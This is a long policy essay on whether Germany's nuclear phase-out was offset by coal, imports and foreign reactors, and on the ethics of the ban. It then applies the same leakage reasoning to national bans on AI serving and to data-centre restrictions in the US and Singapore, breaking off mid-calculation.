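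The same disagreement came back after the last reactors closed in April 2023. Fraunhofer ISE's *One Year Since Germany's Nuclear Exit* (2024) compares the first twelve months without nuclear power with the twelve months before. Renewable output rose by 33 TWh to about 270 TWh, slightly more than the 29.5 TWh the reactors had supplied. Bruno Burger, who runs the institute's electricity data service, concluded that renewables had replaced nuclear power. Fossil output fell by 26% to 154.4 TWh, and the load (consumption plus grid losses) fell by 2.1%. Germany went from net exports of 21.3 TWh to net imports of 23 TWh, which Burger attributed to cheap renewable electricity from the Alps and Scandinavia.

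These figures show that German coal plants did not simply burn more after the last reactors closed, but they fit more than one account of what replaced what. The swing in trade was 44.3 TWh, and fossil output fell by about 54 TWh. These totals are equally consistent with renewables replacing the reactors and imports replacing coal and gas, or with imports more than replacing the reactors and renewables replacing coal and gas.

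Keeping the last three reactors open would hardly have changed how much wind and solar power Germany could have generated within a single year. Their electricity would have reduced imports, increased exports or cut fossil output even further. Agora Energiewende largely agrees with Fraunhofer on the long-term trend, crediting renewables and greater efficiency with limiting the need for imports. But it concedes that new renewables did not immediately make up for the last reactors. It also points to higher carbon prices, which made coal plants more expensive to run than gas plants and so reduced Germany's exports of coal power.

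The assumption that renewables would have grown at the same pace is less safe over ten or twenty years. Mathias Mier of the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, argued that keeping the last three reactors would have discouraged investment in wind and solar power. Longer lifetimes would therefore have saved little gas and, in the medium term, no carbon dioxide, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German nuclear extension would not reduce CO2 emissions*. There is some evidence of a link between the two policies, as Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35% after the 2011 decision.

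Jarvis and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming that, without the phase-out, Germany would have built renewables more slowly and produced 30 TWh a year less from them by 2017. This reduced the extra fossil output they attributed to the phase-out by only about 5 TWh a year, and lowered the cost in the working paper from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. They regard 30 TWh as an upper bound. German law guaranteed the owners of wind and solar plants a fixed price above the market price, so cheap nuclear electricity would not have made those plants less profitable. The argument that extra renewables offset the costs of the phase-out therefore requires a much stronger political effect than the change in the target suggests.

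At the other extreme, WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from a group that campaigns for nuclear power, attributes almost all of the replacement to fossil fuels, with coal alone supplying 98% until 2023. It estimates that the phase-out had added 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by March 2026. Jarvis and colleagues, who also hold renewables constant in their main estimate, calculate that hard coal and lignite together replaced only 65% of the lost output, while gas and trade covered most of the rest.

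In *Germany's Nuclear Phase Out*, Kunz and Weigt compared earlier model forecasts with what happened in the years just after 2011. The modellers had correctly expected a smaller export surplus and slight increases in both fossil and renewable generation. Together with the estimates above, this makes it hard to argue that a single source replaced the reactors. The best-supported answer for 2011 to 2017 is that German coal replaced most of the lost output, followed by foreign plants and German gas. For the last three reactors, the evidence comes mainly from models.

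### Power plants in other countries

Jarvis and colleagues had left out the effects across the border. Vargas Aranda, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied these in *Cross-border impacts of nuclear phase-out policies on the European power system*. They work for the French atomic energy commission (CEA), a state body that develops nuclear technology and therefore has an interest in the outcome, though they built their model on open-source software and used technical data from ENTSO-E.

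The model covers 36 countries in 53 bidding zones. For every hour of 2030, it calculates the cheapest way to meet demand, taking into account fuel and carbon costs, plant outages, plant start-up times, and the limits of the lines between zones. The team ran it with the weather of 34 different years. In the baseline scenario, Germany and Belgium have closed all their reactors. In an extension scenario, each has kept 4 GW, which in Germany's case corresponds to the last three reactors. The team also modelled the policy the two countries had adopted, with 2 GW in Belgium and none in Germany, but dropped it from the main analysis because its effects were a smaller version of those in the extension scenario.

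Keeping the 8 GW would reduce European emissions in 2030 by 16.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 5% of all emissions from electricity. Germany accounts for 5.4 million tonnes of the reduction and Belgium for 3.9 million. About 45% would occur in other countries, so nearly half of the carbon dioxide from the two phase-outs would count toward the emissions of countries that had not decided on them.

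Distance from Germany explains only part of the pattern. The Netherlands burns gas to produce electricity for export, and would burn less if Germany and Belgium needed less of that electricity. Poland and Italy could import more electricity and run fewer fossil plants of their own. Emissions in Norway, Sweden and Switzerland would barely change, because those countries have few fossil plants to turn down.

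In the model's results for Germany alone, the 4 GW would produce 25.9 TWh a year, of which 14.3 TWh would displace other plants in Germany and 11.6 TWh would reduce imports or add to exports. Trade therefore accounts for 45% of the effect, compared with 19% for the earlier closures. The 45% matches the share of emissions abroad only by coincidence, since that share covers both countries' reactors. Part of the gap between 45% and 19% may come from the methods, since one study extrapolates from how plants actually ran and the other calculates the cheapest way to run them. But it is plausible that trade's share has also grown, because Germany had plenty of coal plants that were cheap to run between 2011 and 2017, and higher carbon prices have since made them less competitive with plants abroad.

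Glynos and Scharf found a similar split over a much shorter period. In *Postponing Germany's nuclear phase-out*, they modelled the decision to keep the last three reactors open from January to April 2023. The extra months reduced gas-fired generation in Europe by 2.9 TWh, with 1.6 TWh of the reduction in Germany and 1.3 TWh, again about 45%, abroad.

Both results come from models that hold the rest of the power system fixed. Vargas Aranda and colleagues added reactors without removing any wind farms or gas plants, so their scenario excludes the slower growth of renewables that Mier attributes to nuclear power. They also represented each type of fossil plant by one typical technology, kept demand fixed, and advise readers to treat the results as trends rather than forecasts. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the finding that a large part of the response happens abroad is more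 reliable because it follows from how closely the markets are connected.

### Whether foreign reactors ran harder

Critics of the phase-out have long said that Germany would close its own reactors only to buy nuclear power from France. Matthes and colleagues and Loreck and colleagues, all at the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, denied this in studies for WWF and Greenpeace. They argued that French reactors already run whenever they can, so closing a German reactor cannot make them produce more, and the extra electricity has to come from idle plants that burn coal or gas.

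The costs in the working paper by Jarvis and colleagues show why this is usually right. A reactor costs around $10 per megawatt-hour to run, while the average German wholesale price was about $45 without the phase-out and $47 with it. A French reactor that can run will run at either price, but a gas plant that costs $46 per megawatt-hour to run is worth starting only at the higher price.

Matthes and colleagues also looked at March and April 2011. Deliveries from France rose, but hourly data showed no sign that French reactors had increased their output to supply them. The price of carbon permits also rose, as one would expect if fossil plants had generated the replacement power. They concluded that the extra imports came from coal and gas plants in France and the Netherlands and, for a while, from lignite plants in the Czech Republic. Loreck and colleagues found that over 2011 as a whole,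 Germany also bought more electricity from France than in 2010, without any increase in French nuclear production.

French nuclear output rose after the last German reactors closed in 2023, but many French reactors had been out of service in 2022 and were coming back, as they would have whatever Germany decided. A reactor's availability depends far more on repairs and inspections than on demand in a neighbouring country.

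The Öko-Institut should not have ruled out all additional production. Loreck and colleagues themselves write that France exports nuclear electricity when it would otherwise have to cut production. In those hours, more German demand would let French reactors produce more if the transmission lines have spare capacity. This is most likely in sunny or windy hours with very low prices, which become more common as countries build more renewables.

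In the extension scenario, Germany and Belgium's combined net exports to the rest of Europe are 26.3 TWh higher in 2030, and emissions in the rest of Europe are about 7.2 million tonnes lower. An efficient gas plant emits around 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so if the exports displaced only gas power, emissions would fall by about 9 million tonnes. If they also displaced coal power, emissions would fall by more. Some of the displaced electricity, probably a fifth or more, must therefore have come from plants without emissions. These could be wind farms or dams as well as reactors, and the published results do not separate them. Still, nuclear leakage in 2030 appears to be small but not zero.

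Over decades, the phase-out could also affect how long foreign owners keep their reactors open and whether they build new ones, because it raises electricity prices and reactors earn more when prices rise. Vargas Aranda and colleagues found that France as a whole would be worse off if Germany and Belgium had kept their reactors, because French producers would lose more from lower prices than French consumers would gain. By the same logic, the phase-out benefits the owners of French reactors.

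The incentive is modest, at least for the earlier closures. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that these raised the German wholesale price by $1.80 per megawatt-hour. A 1 GW reactor running 80% of the time produces 7 TWh a year, so if prices abroad had risen by as much, its owner would have earned about $13 million more a year. Extending a German reactor's life would require an investment of roughly €500 million, according to an estimate they cite. The effect on prices can be larger in a crisis. Glynos and Scharf found that the German price in early 2023 would have been almost €9 per megawatt-hour higher without the last three reactors.

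Politics has probably mattered more than either. Belgium repealed its own phase-out law after Russia cut gas supplies to Europe, and extended the life of 2 GW of reactors. High electricity prices were part of the background to that decision, and German closures had contributed to them, but nobody can say whether Belgium would have decided differently with more German reactors on the grid. *German Nuclear Policy Reconsidered*, an earlier modelling study of the European market, found that an accelerated German phase-out would lead owners to keep existing fossil plants open longer and add a moderate amount of new capacity. This suggests that fossil plants are the main response in the long run too. None of these studies measures how the phase-out affected the lifetimes of foreign reactors, so this part of the leakage rate remains unknown.

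### The European emissions cap

Higher emissions from power plants do not necessarily raise Europe's total emissions. Under the EU's emissions trading system, power plants and large factories must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the number of allowances. If German coal plants emit more after a reactor closes, they need allowances that other companies would have used. The price rises until someone else emits less. *German nuclear phase-out* (2011), from the French climate research institute I4CE, predicted that the phase-out would raise allowance prices.

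On this basis, the German federal environment agency (UBA 2011) argued that burning more coal and gas after an early phase-out would not raise emissions in the EU. Matthes and colleagues wrote that cuts elsewhere would fully compensate for the extra emissions. Both claims are correct if the cap is fixed and companies need every allowance. For much of the 2010s, though, companies held a large surplus, so German coal plants could use allowances that nobody needed at the time. Since 2019 the EU has moved part of the surplus into a reserve, and since 2023 it has cancelled many of the allowances held there. A coal plant that uses surplus allowances leaves fewer for the EU to cancel, so its emissions are no longer fully offset.

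The CEA team's figure of 16.4 million tonnes does not include any such adjustment, because their model fixes the carbon price and lets total emissions rise and fall. Under a strict cap, the price would change and much of the difference would disappear. The figure is best read as the pressure that the two phase-outs put on the cap, which other companies would relieve at some cost to themselves.

The cap also covers carbon dioxide but not the sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles that coal plants release, which harm people living downwind. If a cement works in another country cuts its carbon emissions and frees up allowances, the air near a German coal plant gets no cleaner. In the working paper by Jarvis and colleagues, carbon dioxide accounts for only $1.8 billion of the $12.2 billion annual cost, so even a perfectly strict cap would leave most of the estimated harm in place.

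## Which reasons for the German ban survive the imports

Most of the reasons for the phase-out still hold when Germany imports electricity, because they concern reactors and waste rather than the electricity people use. A closed German reactor can't melt down or produce more spent fuel. Imports do more to weaken the view that Germany should have no part in nuclear power, and they somewhat weaken the hope that other countries would follow its example. The most serious objection to the phase-out, the air pollution from coal plants, has little to do with imports.

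### What the Ethics Commission wrote about imports

After the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Merkel appointed the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply to judge the ethics of nuclear power. Its 17 members included scientists, former politicians, a cardinal, a Protestant bishop and a trade union leader. Eight weeks later, the commission's report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), recommended closing all German reactors within ten years.

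The members disagreed about how to think about nuclear risk. Some held what the report calls the categorical position, that nobody can put limits on the damage from a nuclear disaster, so nobody can weigh it against other harms or has the right to impose it on others. Others held the relativising position, that people should compare the probable consequences of every energy source and choose the least risky. Both groups concluded that Germany should close its reactors as soon as less risky sources could replace them.

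The Ethics Commission wrote that Germany could not simply replace the lost output by "buying additional power from nuclear plants in neighbouring countries", because this would contradict the principle of a responsible withdrawal. It expected Germany to manage without importing nuclear power. But it also advised against complete self-sufficiency in electricity, and thought imports would become a problem only if they conflicted with Germany's own targets for changing its energy supply.

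These passages are consistent if the objection was to a plan that replaced German reactors with foreign ones. The word "additional" supports this reading. French reactors would mostly have run anyway, so Germany has bought a good deal of nuclear electricity without causing much more to be generated. But a strict reader could still object to any import of nuclear power.

The federal government was more concerned about dependence. *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft* (2011), its key points for the new energy policy, said that Germany did not want to depend on imported electricity. The federal environment agency (UBA) considered imports unnecessary for a secure supply and attributed that spring's rise in imports mainly to prices.

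### Accidents on German soil

The commission's main reason for the phase-out was to rule out future nuclear risks in Germany. Its members acknowledged that Fukushima had not changed Germany's reactors, but the accident had shown that a disaster could happen in a rich, technically advanced country and exceed what engineers had planned for.

Imports leave this argument intact. A French reactor that supplies a German factory adds nothing to the risk at Isar 2, which no longer runs. (Some danger remains at the German sites until workers have removed the spent fuel and dismantled the plants.)

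Germany's highest court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2016), upheld most of the 2011 phase-out law when reactor operators challenged it, though it objected to how the law treated some of the companies' older generating allowances and recent investments. The court accepted that foreign reactors near the border still exposed Germany to nuclear risk, but held that the phase-out was suitable for its purpose because a law's suitability depends mainly on what it achieves within the country. A law is suitable if it can contribute to its aim at all, so the ruling doesn't show that the reduction in risk was large or worth its cost.

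How much a person gained also depends on where they live. The Swiss reactor at Leibstadt stands on the Rhine, across from the German district of Waldshut. An accident there would happen outside Germany but could still harm people in Waldshut. Closing Isar 2, some 300 kilometres away, did little to reduce their risk. The argument from German soil justifies removing the reactors that Germany controls, but closing them doesn't guarantee anyone in Germany a life without a reactor nearby.

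### Accidents that reach Germany from abroad

If the aim is to protect people in Germany from fallout, a reactor's location matters only because of distance and wind. Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, estimated how much of the risk came from each side of the border. They used an atmospheric model to simulate releases from all of the world's roughly 440 civilian reactors over a year of weather, scaling the Chernobyl release to each reactor's capacity.

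On average, about 8% of the radioactive caesium fell within 50 kilometres of the reactor, and about half travelled more than 1,000 kilometres. Switching off all 17 German reactors cut the expected caesium fallout in Germany roughly in half, but it was still among the highest in the world. Switching off the reactors in France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the Czech Republic instead would have reduced German fallout more. Jos Lelieveld concluded that countries should consider a coordinated phase-out, according to the Max Planck Society's *Probability of contamination from severe nuclear reactor accidents is higher than expected*.

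Critics of the study mostly disputed its estimate of how often accidents happen. The team assumed one major accident per 5,000 years of reactor operation, based on Chernobyl and the three Fukushima meltdowns. Lelieveld, Lawrence and Kunkel (2013), in *Comment on "Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents"*, noted that the US nuclear regulator's assumptions from 1990 implied one major release per million years. An error in this rate would not affect the halving, because it would change the risk from German and foreign reactors by the same factor. But the team also gave every reactor the same probability of an accident, so if German reactors were safer than French ones, closing them removed less than half of the risk.

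Imports add to the risk from abroad only if they cause foreign reactors to run longer or new ones to be built. The French plant at Cattenom has four reactors about a dozen kilometres from the Saarland. It poses a real danger to Germany, but German imports do not cause that danger, because the plant would almost certainly keep running if Germany stopped buying French electricity.

The Tihange nuclear plant in Belgium is a harder case. It is about 60 kilometres from Aachen and usually upwind of it. Belgium extended the lives of two reactors by ten years, and one of them is at Tihange, which adds ten years of accident risk there. If the German closures contributed to Belgium's decision, that added risk would reduce their benefit.

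The Ethics Commission had warned that neighbours might keep running reactors that passed a European safety test but failed the German criteria, and try to sell the electricity to Germany. It called for binding European safety rules, with sanctions for poorly designed or badly run plants, and stricter rules on liability. The phase-out can protect Germany from only part of the risk, and protection from the rest depends on agreements with other countries.

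### Nuclear waste

Highly radioactive waste needs secure storage for many thousands of years, and Germany has no permanent site for it. The commission called this a heavy burden on future generations. It also believed that Germans would agree on a site more easily once they knew when the last reactor would close, because a closing date limits how much waste the site must hold.

Both arguments remain strong despite the imports. The waste from generating imported electricity stays with the country that produced it or with whoever that country pays to take it, so imports don't add to the waste Germany has to store. The Bundesverfassungsgericht counted a smaller disposal problem among the benefits of closing the reactors earlier. The commission insisted that Germany dispose of its own waste at home, so the phase-out does not rely on sending that waste abroad.

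The argument is weaker if waste is equally bad wherever it is. A large reactor discharges very roughly 3 tonnes of spent fuel per TWh, so the 14 to 17 TWh of nuclear electricity that Germany used in 2025 left around 50 tonnes in other countries. But most of this waste would have existed without the German imports. By the same estimate, the last three German reactors would have produced nearly 90 tonnes a year.

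### Refusing to take part

Some opponents of nuclear power care less about the size of the risk than about Germany's part in it. If nobody may expose others to the possibility of a nuclear disaster, a country should not profit when someone else does. People near the French nuclear plant at Cattenom live with that possibility partly so that a factory in Stuttgart can have cheap electricity. For anyone who holds the categorical position, imports weaken this reason for the ban more than any other.

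One defence is that Germany's purchases make almost no difference to how much foreign reactors produce, but that may not be enough. Many vegetarians would refuse leftover meat that was about to go in the bin, even though eating it wouldn't cause any more animals to die. Someone who objects to nuclear power in the same way would want Germany to stop using it even if every French reactor kept running.

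Another defence is that a German buyer in the day-ahead auction doesn't choose to buy from a nuclear plant. This reduces the responsibility of individual buyers more than that of the state, because the state takes part in the common market knowing that several of its neighbours run reactors.

The imports are easier to defend on the relativising position. The Ethics Commission said that such an assessment can justifiably favour nuclear power in one country and oppose it in another, because the alternatives differ. A German who closed the reactors on these grounds need not think France is doing anything wrong, and can buy French electricity with a clear conscience. The commission never settled which position was right, but it said that people could accept its recommendation without opposing nuclear power in principle. The official case for the phase-out therefore does not depend on a refusal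 to take part.

### Setting an example

The commission hoped that Germany would show the world how an industrial country could give up nuclear power and still prosper. It predicted that success would have a huge impact abroad and counter the common opinion that protecting the climate requires nuclear power.

Germany's ban can set an example only if other governments believe that they could do the same. Germany could have managed without foreign reactors by running its idle coal and gas plants, though at a higher cost and with more pollution. If it had managed only because France had reactors next door, its example would discourage isolated countries.

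Other countries may not have followed Germany's example. In 2019 Jarvis and colleagues listed Italy, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland as countries with phase-out policies, but Belgium changed course after the gas crisis. Germany's imports of nuclear electricity are therefore not an obvious reason why the example failed there. Germany's use of coal probably weakened the example more than the imports did, because the phase-out was meant to show that a country could protect the climate without nuclear power.

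Germany's influence as an example does depend on its reputation, though. Foreign governments may dismiss its experience if they believe it secretly relies on French reactors, so even an unfair accusation of hypocrisy can do harm.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Since the closures began, critics have accused Germany of calling nuclear power too dangerous for its own people while buying it from countries whose people bear the danger. They say Germany either does not believe its own argument or is happy to let others take the risk.

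This criticism combines two complaints that need different evidence. One is that Germany's conduct is inconsistent with its principles, and flow tracing provides evidence about this. The other is that the phase-out is ineffective because the imports cancel out what the closures achieved, for which the relevant evidence is the leakage rate.

A policy can be inconsistent without being ineffective, or the reverse. Suppose a country bans nuclear power as wrong in itself but buys a little nuclear electricity from a neighbour whose reactors would have run anyway. It has broken its principle, but the ban has still removed all the risk from its own reactors. Now suppose a country closes its reactors only to reduce the risk of accidents, and the neighbour builds the same number just across the border. The country has not contradicted itself, but its policy has failed to reduce that risk.

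Germany is closer to the first case, but only for people who share the categorical position. Importing nuclear electricity breaks no rule Germany has set for itself. A politician who told voters that German homes no longer used nuclear electricity would be wrong, but that error would not undermine the reasons for closing the reactors.

The fuel industry is stronger evidence of inconsistency than the imports. Germany licenses the enrichment plant at Gronau and the fuel factory at Lingen, which both supply reactors abroad. The Ethics Commission warned that nuclear material could reach terrorists or be used for weapons, and thought that only closing off the sources of the material could fully prevent this. Enrichment is among the civilian activities closest to making a bomb, so a government that closed power plants because of this warning would need to explain why it still licenses Gronau.

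(The reactor operators accused parliament of a different contradiction, because it had extended the reactors' lives in 2010 and reversed course months later without any new evidence of danger. The Bundesverfassungsgericht replied that parliament may respond to a change in how much risk the public will accept. It did not consider whether importing nuclear power was hypocritical.)

### A break-even condition for leakage

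A short calculation shows how much leakage would make the phase-out ineffective against nuclear accidents. The ban removes an amount *q* of nuclear output at home, with a hazard *h* per unit, such as the expected harm from accidents per TWh. A share *L* of that output reappears abroad, with a hazard *f* per unit.

Before the ban, the hazard from this output is *h* × *q*. Afterwards it is *f* × *L* × *q*. The total hazard falls only if

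*f* × *L* × *q* < *h* × *q*

Dividing both sides by *f* × *q* gives the break-even condition:

*L* < *h* / *f*

The hazards in this example are invented. A country closes reactors that produced 50 TWh a year, with a hazard of 2 units per TWh, or 100 units in total. The leakage rate is 20%, so foreign reactors produce 10 TWh more.

| Hazard per TWh abroad | Hazard from the extra foreign output | Change in total hazard | Break-even leakage rate |
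|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10 units | −90 units | 200% |
| 2 units | 20 units | −80 units | 100% |
| 8 units | 80 units | −20 units | 25% |
| 12 units | 120 units | +20 units | 17% |

If foreign reactors are as safe as domestic ones, the ban reduces the total hazard at any leakage rate below 100%. In the last row, the ban increases the total hazard because the foreign reactors are six times as dangerous and the leakage rate is above one sixth.

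For the closures of 2011 to 2017, the leakage rate for nuclear generation was at most about 19%, so total hazard would have risen only if the extra foreign output was more than five times as hazardous per TWh as the German output it replaced. Lelieveld and colleagues gave all reactors the same accident probability, which makes the hazard per TWh roughly equal in Germany and abroad. Nothing suggests that French or Swiss reactors are five times as hazardous as German ones.

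The condition is even easier to meet if only harm in Germany counts. In the fallout simulation, the neighbouring countries had more than four times as many reactors as Germany but contributed a similar amount to German fallout. An average reactor in a neighbouring country therefore posed about a quarter as much risk to Germany as a German one, and the break-even leakage rate would be around 400%. This average doesn't apply to Cattenom and Leibstadt because they are so close to Germany, and the break-even rate for extra output there would be nearer 100%.

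The calculation treats hazard as proportional to output, which is reasonable for waste but less so for accidents. A reactor is hardly more likely to melt down when it runs at 90% of capacity instead of 85%, but keeping it open for ten more years adds ten years of risk. The lifetime extension at Tihange therefore adds more accident risk than a few extra hours of French output, and a leakage rate for accident risk should ideally be based on years of operation.

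### Coal and the people who bear the harm

The break-even condition covers only the output that reappears as nuclear power. Most of the lost German output did not, and whatever replaced it caused harm of its own. If coal replaces a share *r* of the output and causes harm *c* per unit, measured on the same scale, total harm falls only if

*f* × *L* + *c* × *r* < *h*

In the second row of the table, *h* and *f* are both 2 and the leakage rate is 20%. If coal replaces 65% of the output, the ban does more harm than good when coal causes more than about 2.5 units of harm per TWh, which is only a quarter more than nuclear power causes. The ban can therefore fail even though it easily passes the test for leakage.

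The real figures are less favourable to the phase-out. The closures of 2011 to 2017 removed the output of seven to eight large reactors. At one major accident per 5,000 reactor-years, the pessimistic rate in the fallout study, this avoids about one accident every 660 years. Jarvis and colleagues attributed 1,100 deaths a year to air pollution. To match that toll over 660 years, the accident would have to kill around 700,000 people, or around 300,000 using their lower estimate. Most estimates of the Chernobyl death toll range from several thousand to tens of thousands.

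Nuclear accidents can do other harm besides killing people. Lelieveld and colleagues estimated that one major accident in Western Europe would contaminate land where about 28 million people live, though they used a low threshold for contamination and a release as large as Chernobyl's. The Ethics Commission also considered it reasonable to treat one enormous disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same expected damage. This can change how nuclear power compares with coal, but not how German reactors compare with foreign ones, because it increases *h* and *f* alike.

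The phase-out is still hard to justify by the commission's own test. The commission wanted reactors to run until less risky sources could replace them. It thought fossil fuels met this standard, though less well than renewables, provided that Germany kept to its climate targets. It said little about deaths from coal smoke. Evidence from 2011 to 2017 suggests that closing coal plants first would have saved more lives.

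Adding up harms also hides who suffers them. Even within Germany, the public would have borne most of the cost of a nuclear disaster, while the companies operating the plants took the profits. In a presentation to the commission, *Gesellschaftliche Aspekte einer sicheren Energieversorgung*, Matthes (2011) put the possible damage at more than 1,000 times the financial cover that operators had to hold.

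When Germany imports nuclear electricity, its consumers get cheaper power and the foreign plant's owner gets the money, while people who live near the plant carry much of the risk. A German ban that moved reactors to France could lower the total hazard and still be unfair to the people living near them. Nuclear power in France can also be unfair to Germans. An accident at Cattenom, a French plant that mainly serves French consumers, would endanger villages in the Saarland, whose residents have no vote in France, which decides how long the plant runs.

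## Banning a class of AI at home while buying it from abroad

A country could copy the German phase-out by forbidding companies to run a class of AI models on its territory while letting people there use such models from abroad. A larger share of the banned activity would probably move abroad than in the German case, because data travels more easily than electricity, foreign data centres can expand faster than foreign reactors, and a company can copy a trained model to another country within hours.

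### Four stages at which a law could act

The Atomic Energy Act forbids generating electricity from nuclear power but leaves making the fuel and consuming the electricity legal. AI supply has four stages. A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters, which are numbers, until it performs well on a large body of data. Someone then serves the model, running it in a data centre to answer users' requests. A company sells the service, on its own or inside another product. Finally, people and businesses use it. These stages can take place in different countries. For example, a law firm in Munich might buy a service from an Irish company that runs a Californian model in a Swedish data centre.

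| Stage the law forbids | Foreign supply it leaves open | Nearest equivalent for nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Models served from abroad, and foreign-trained models running in domestic data centres | Closing the fuel factories but running reactors on imported fuel |
| Serving | Any model served from abroad, including models trained at home | The German phase-out |
| Training and serving | Models both trained and served abroad | The phase-out, plus closing the factories at Gronau and Lingen |
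| Offering for sale | Services that users seek out abroad themselves, and free open-weight models | Forbidding utilities to sell nuclear electricity, wherever it comes from |
| Using | None that is legal | Forbidding anyone to consume nuclear electricity |

Serving is the stage of AI most like generating electricity, because both happen on demand. A country that banned only serving could still train models and send them abroad to run, much as the factories at Gronau and Lingen supply foreign reactors.

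A ban on training alone resembles the German phase-out less closely. Training happens before anyone uses the model, and the finished model doesn't wear out with use, whereas a reactor burns its fuel. A country with such a ban could import a foreign model once and then meet all of its demand from its own data centres.

Germany's nuclear ban covers even a reactor that supplies only its owner's factory. A ban on serving AI models would also need to cover companies that run a model only for their own staff. Otherwise, any firm that can afford servers could keep using the banned models within the country.

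Companies have already split stages like these between countries to avoid a local rule. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe in *AI regulation* how Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where the fair-use doctrine protected the copying, and then showed snippets to readers in the EU. Scanning the books in Europe could have made Google liable there, but displaying the snippets did not. The three scholars compare the scanning to training a model and the snippets to deploying it. They see a similar gap in AI law because it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training done elsewhere. Developers therefore have a reason to train their models outside the EU even if they sell them inside it.

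### Data-centre restrictions in the United States

Limits on data centres, where companies train and serve models, are the closest thing in practice to a ban on serving models. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November 2026. The restrictive side won all but the one in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centres.

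*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes the other measures. Ohio had 21 of the 41. The Ohio communities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (MW), and five more, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centres. A measure in Wisconsin requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

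All of these rules concern land and buildings. People in Piqua can use the same chatbots as before the vote, and their requests go to a data centre elsewhere. In this respect the rules resemble the phase-out.

Restrictions on data centres do not single out a class of AI, as a national AI ban would, since a data centre may also store photographs or process payrolls, and voters were worried about water, electricity, noise and land. They also mostly stop new buildings and leave existing ones running. The German equivalent would be the 2002 ban on new reactor licences without the closing dates for old reactors.

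*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) gives more examples of this second limit. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for facilities of 20 MW or more, but allowed two projects already seeking permits to go ahead under the old rules. Independence also paused new applications, but exempted a large project by the company Nebius that was already under review.

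By October 2026, according to Miklian, local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 restrictions on data centres, 534 of them in that year alone. (He counted 42 ballot questions in eight states on 3 November, and found that every one went against data centres. He included only questions specifically about data centres, which may be why Harwood is missing.)

It is less clear how much building these restrictions have prevented. Miklian looked at 110 projects whose counties adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. Only 16% had started construction, against 47% of other projects, but most of the 110 were announced in 2026 and had had little time to start. When he compared projects of similar size announced in the same month, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 17 points fewer starts to 2 points more. More than half of the counties with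 restrictions had no recorded project to stop.

Miklian did not track whether developers moved the refused projects elsewhere. Developers often threaten to do so, which worries officials who want the investment, but residents who only want the building gone have no reason to mind. If many of the projects moved to neighbouring counties, the restrictions would have changed where America's data centres are but not how many it has.

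### Singapore's moratorium and the growth of Johor

Singapore stopped most new data-centre building between 2019 and 2022, and much of the growth that followed took place across the strait in Johor, Malaysia.

Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), an answer to a parliamentary question, explains the pause. Over five years the government had approved 14 data centres on industrial state land with a total capacity of 768 MW (measured by the power their computers can draw), up from 307 MW in the five years before. Data centres use a lot of water and electricity, so the government stopped releasing state land for them and halted new ones on state land already in use. It did not close any data centres or limit what Singaporeans could do online. More than 70 data centres, with a total capacity of about 1,000 MW, were operating in 2021, according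 to the ministry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022).

Singapore's capacity then barely grew. DC Byte's market analysis *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025) put it at 1,072 MW in January 2025. Johor's capacity had grown from 10 MW in 2021 to 397 MW by then. By 2026 it had reached 1,110 MW, making Johor the third-largest market in the Asia-Pacific region after Tokyo and Singapore, according to Mustaffa's *Johor's data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries* (2026). Some data centres went to the Indonesian island of Batam instead, as The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024) reports.

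Some of the companies that built in Johor were Singaporean. A new 64 MW data centre there belongs to a joint venture between Telekom Malaysia and a subsidiary of Singtel, Singapore's largest telephone company. The pause thus moved some of Singapore's industry abroad, along with the electricity demand that had prompted the pause.

The moratorium was only partly responsible for Johor's growth. Fulcrum's *Data Centres, Energy Demand and Sustainability* lists it as one of three causes, along with the worldwide growth of cloud computing and AI and Johor's supply of land, power, water and cable connections. About two thirds of Johor's present capacity has opened since January 2025, more than two years after the moratorium ended.

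Singapore has approved new data centres selectively since 2022, so its limits still push demand across the border. In 2026 it provisionally awarded 200 MW of new capacity, far less than developers had applied for. The rating agency Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to move to Johor, according to Business Today's *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

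Singapore had been approving about 150 MW a year, so three more years at that pace would have added about 460 MW. Johor added almost 390 MW between 2021 and January 2025. This rough comparison suggests that Johor's growth was large enough to make up for most of what Singapore gave up. But Johor's data centres also serve regional companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which might have built there anyway. Estimating a leakage rate would require a counterfactual like the one Jarvis and colleagues built for the German reactors.

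### Power lines and network links

Electricity imports stop growing when the transmission lines are full, as in the earlier example with two zones. Germany's imports in 2025 were about a sixth of its consumption, and it could not import all of its electricity without far more lines.

A country could import nearly all its AI. In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) modelled what would happen if companies built data centres where energy is plentiful and sent computing there through fibre-optic cables. Sending a gigabyte of data takes about 0.06 kilowatt-hours, and companies use only about half the capacity of existing subsea cables.

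Delay sets a limit on distance, but a generous one. For services that need a quick reply, Qu and colleagues allow 100 milliseconds for a request to reach the data centre and the answer to come back, including 5 milliseconds of processing. Light in a fibre takes 0.010 milliseconds per kilometre for the round trip, and cables run about 1.2 times as far as the straight line between two places. The greatest distance *d*, in kilometres, is therefore

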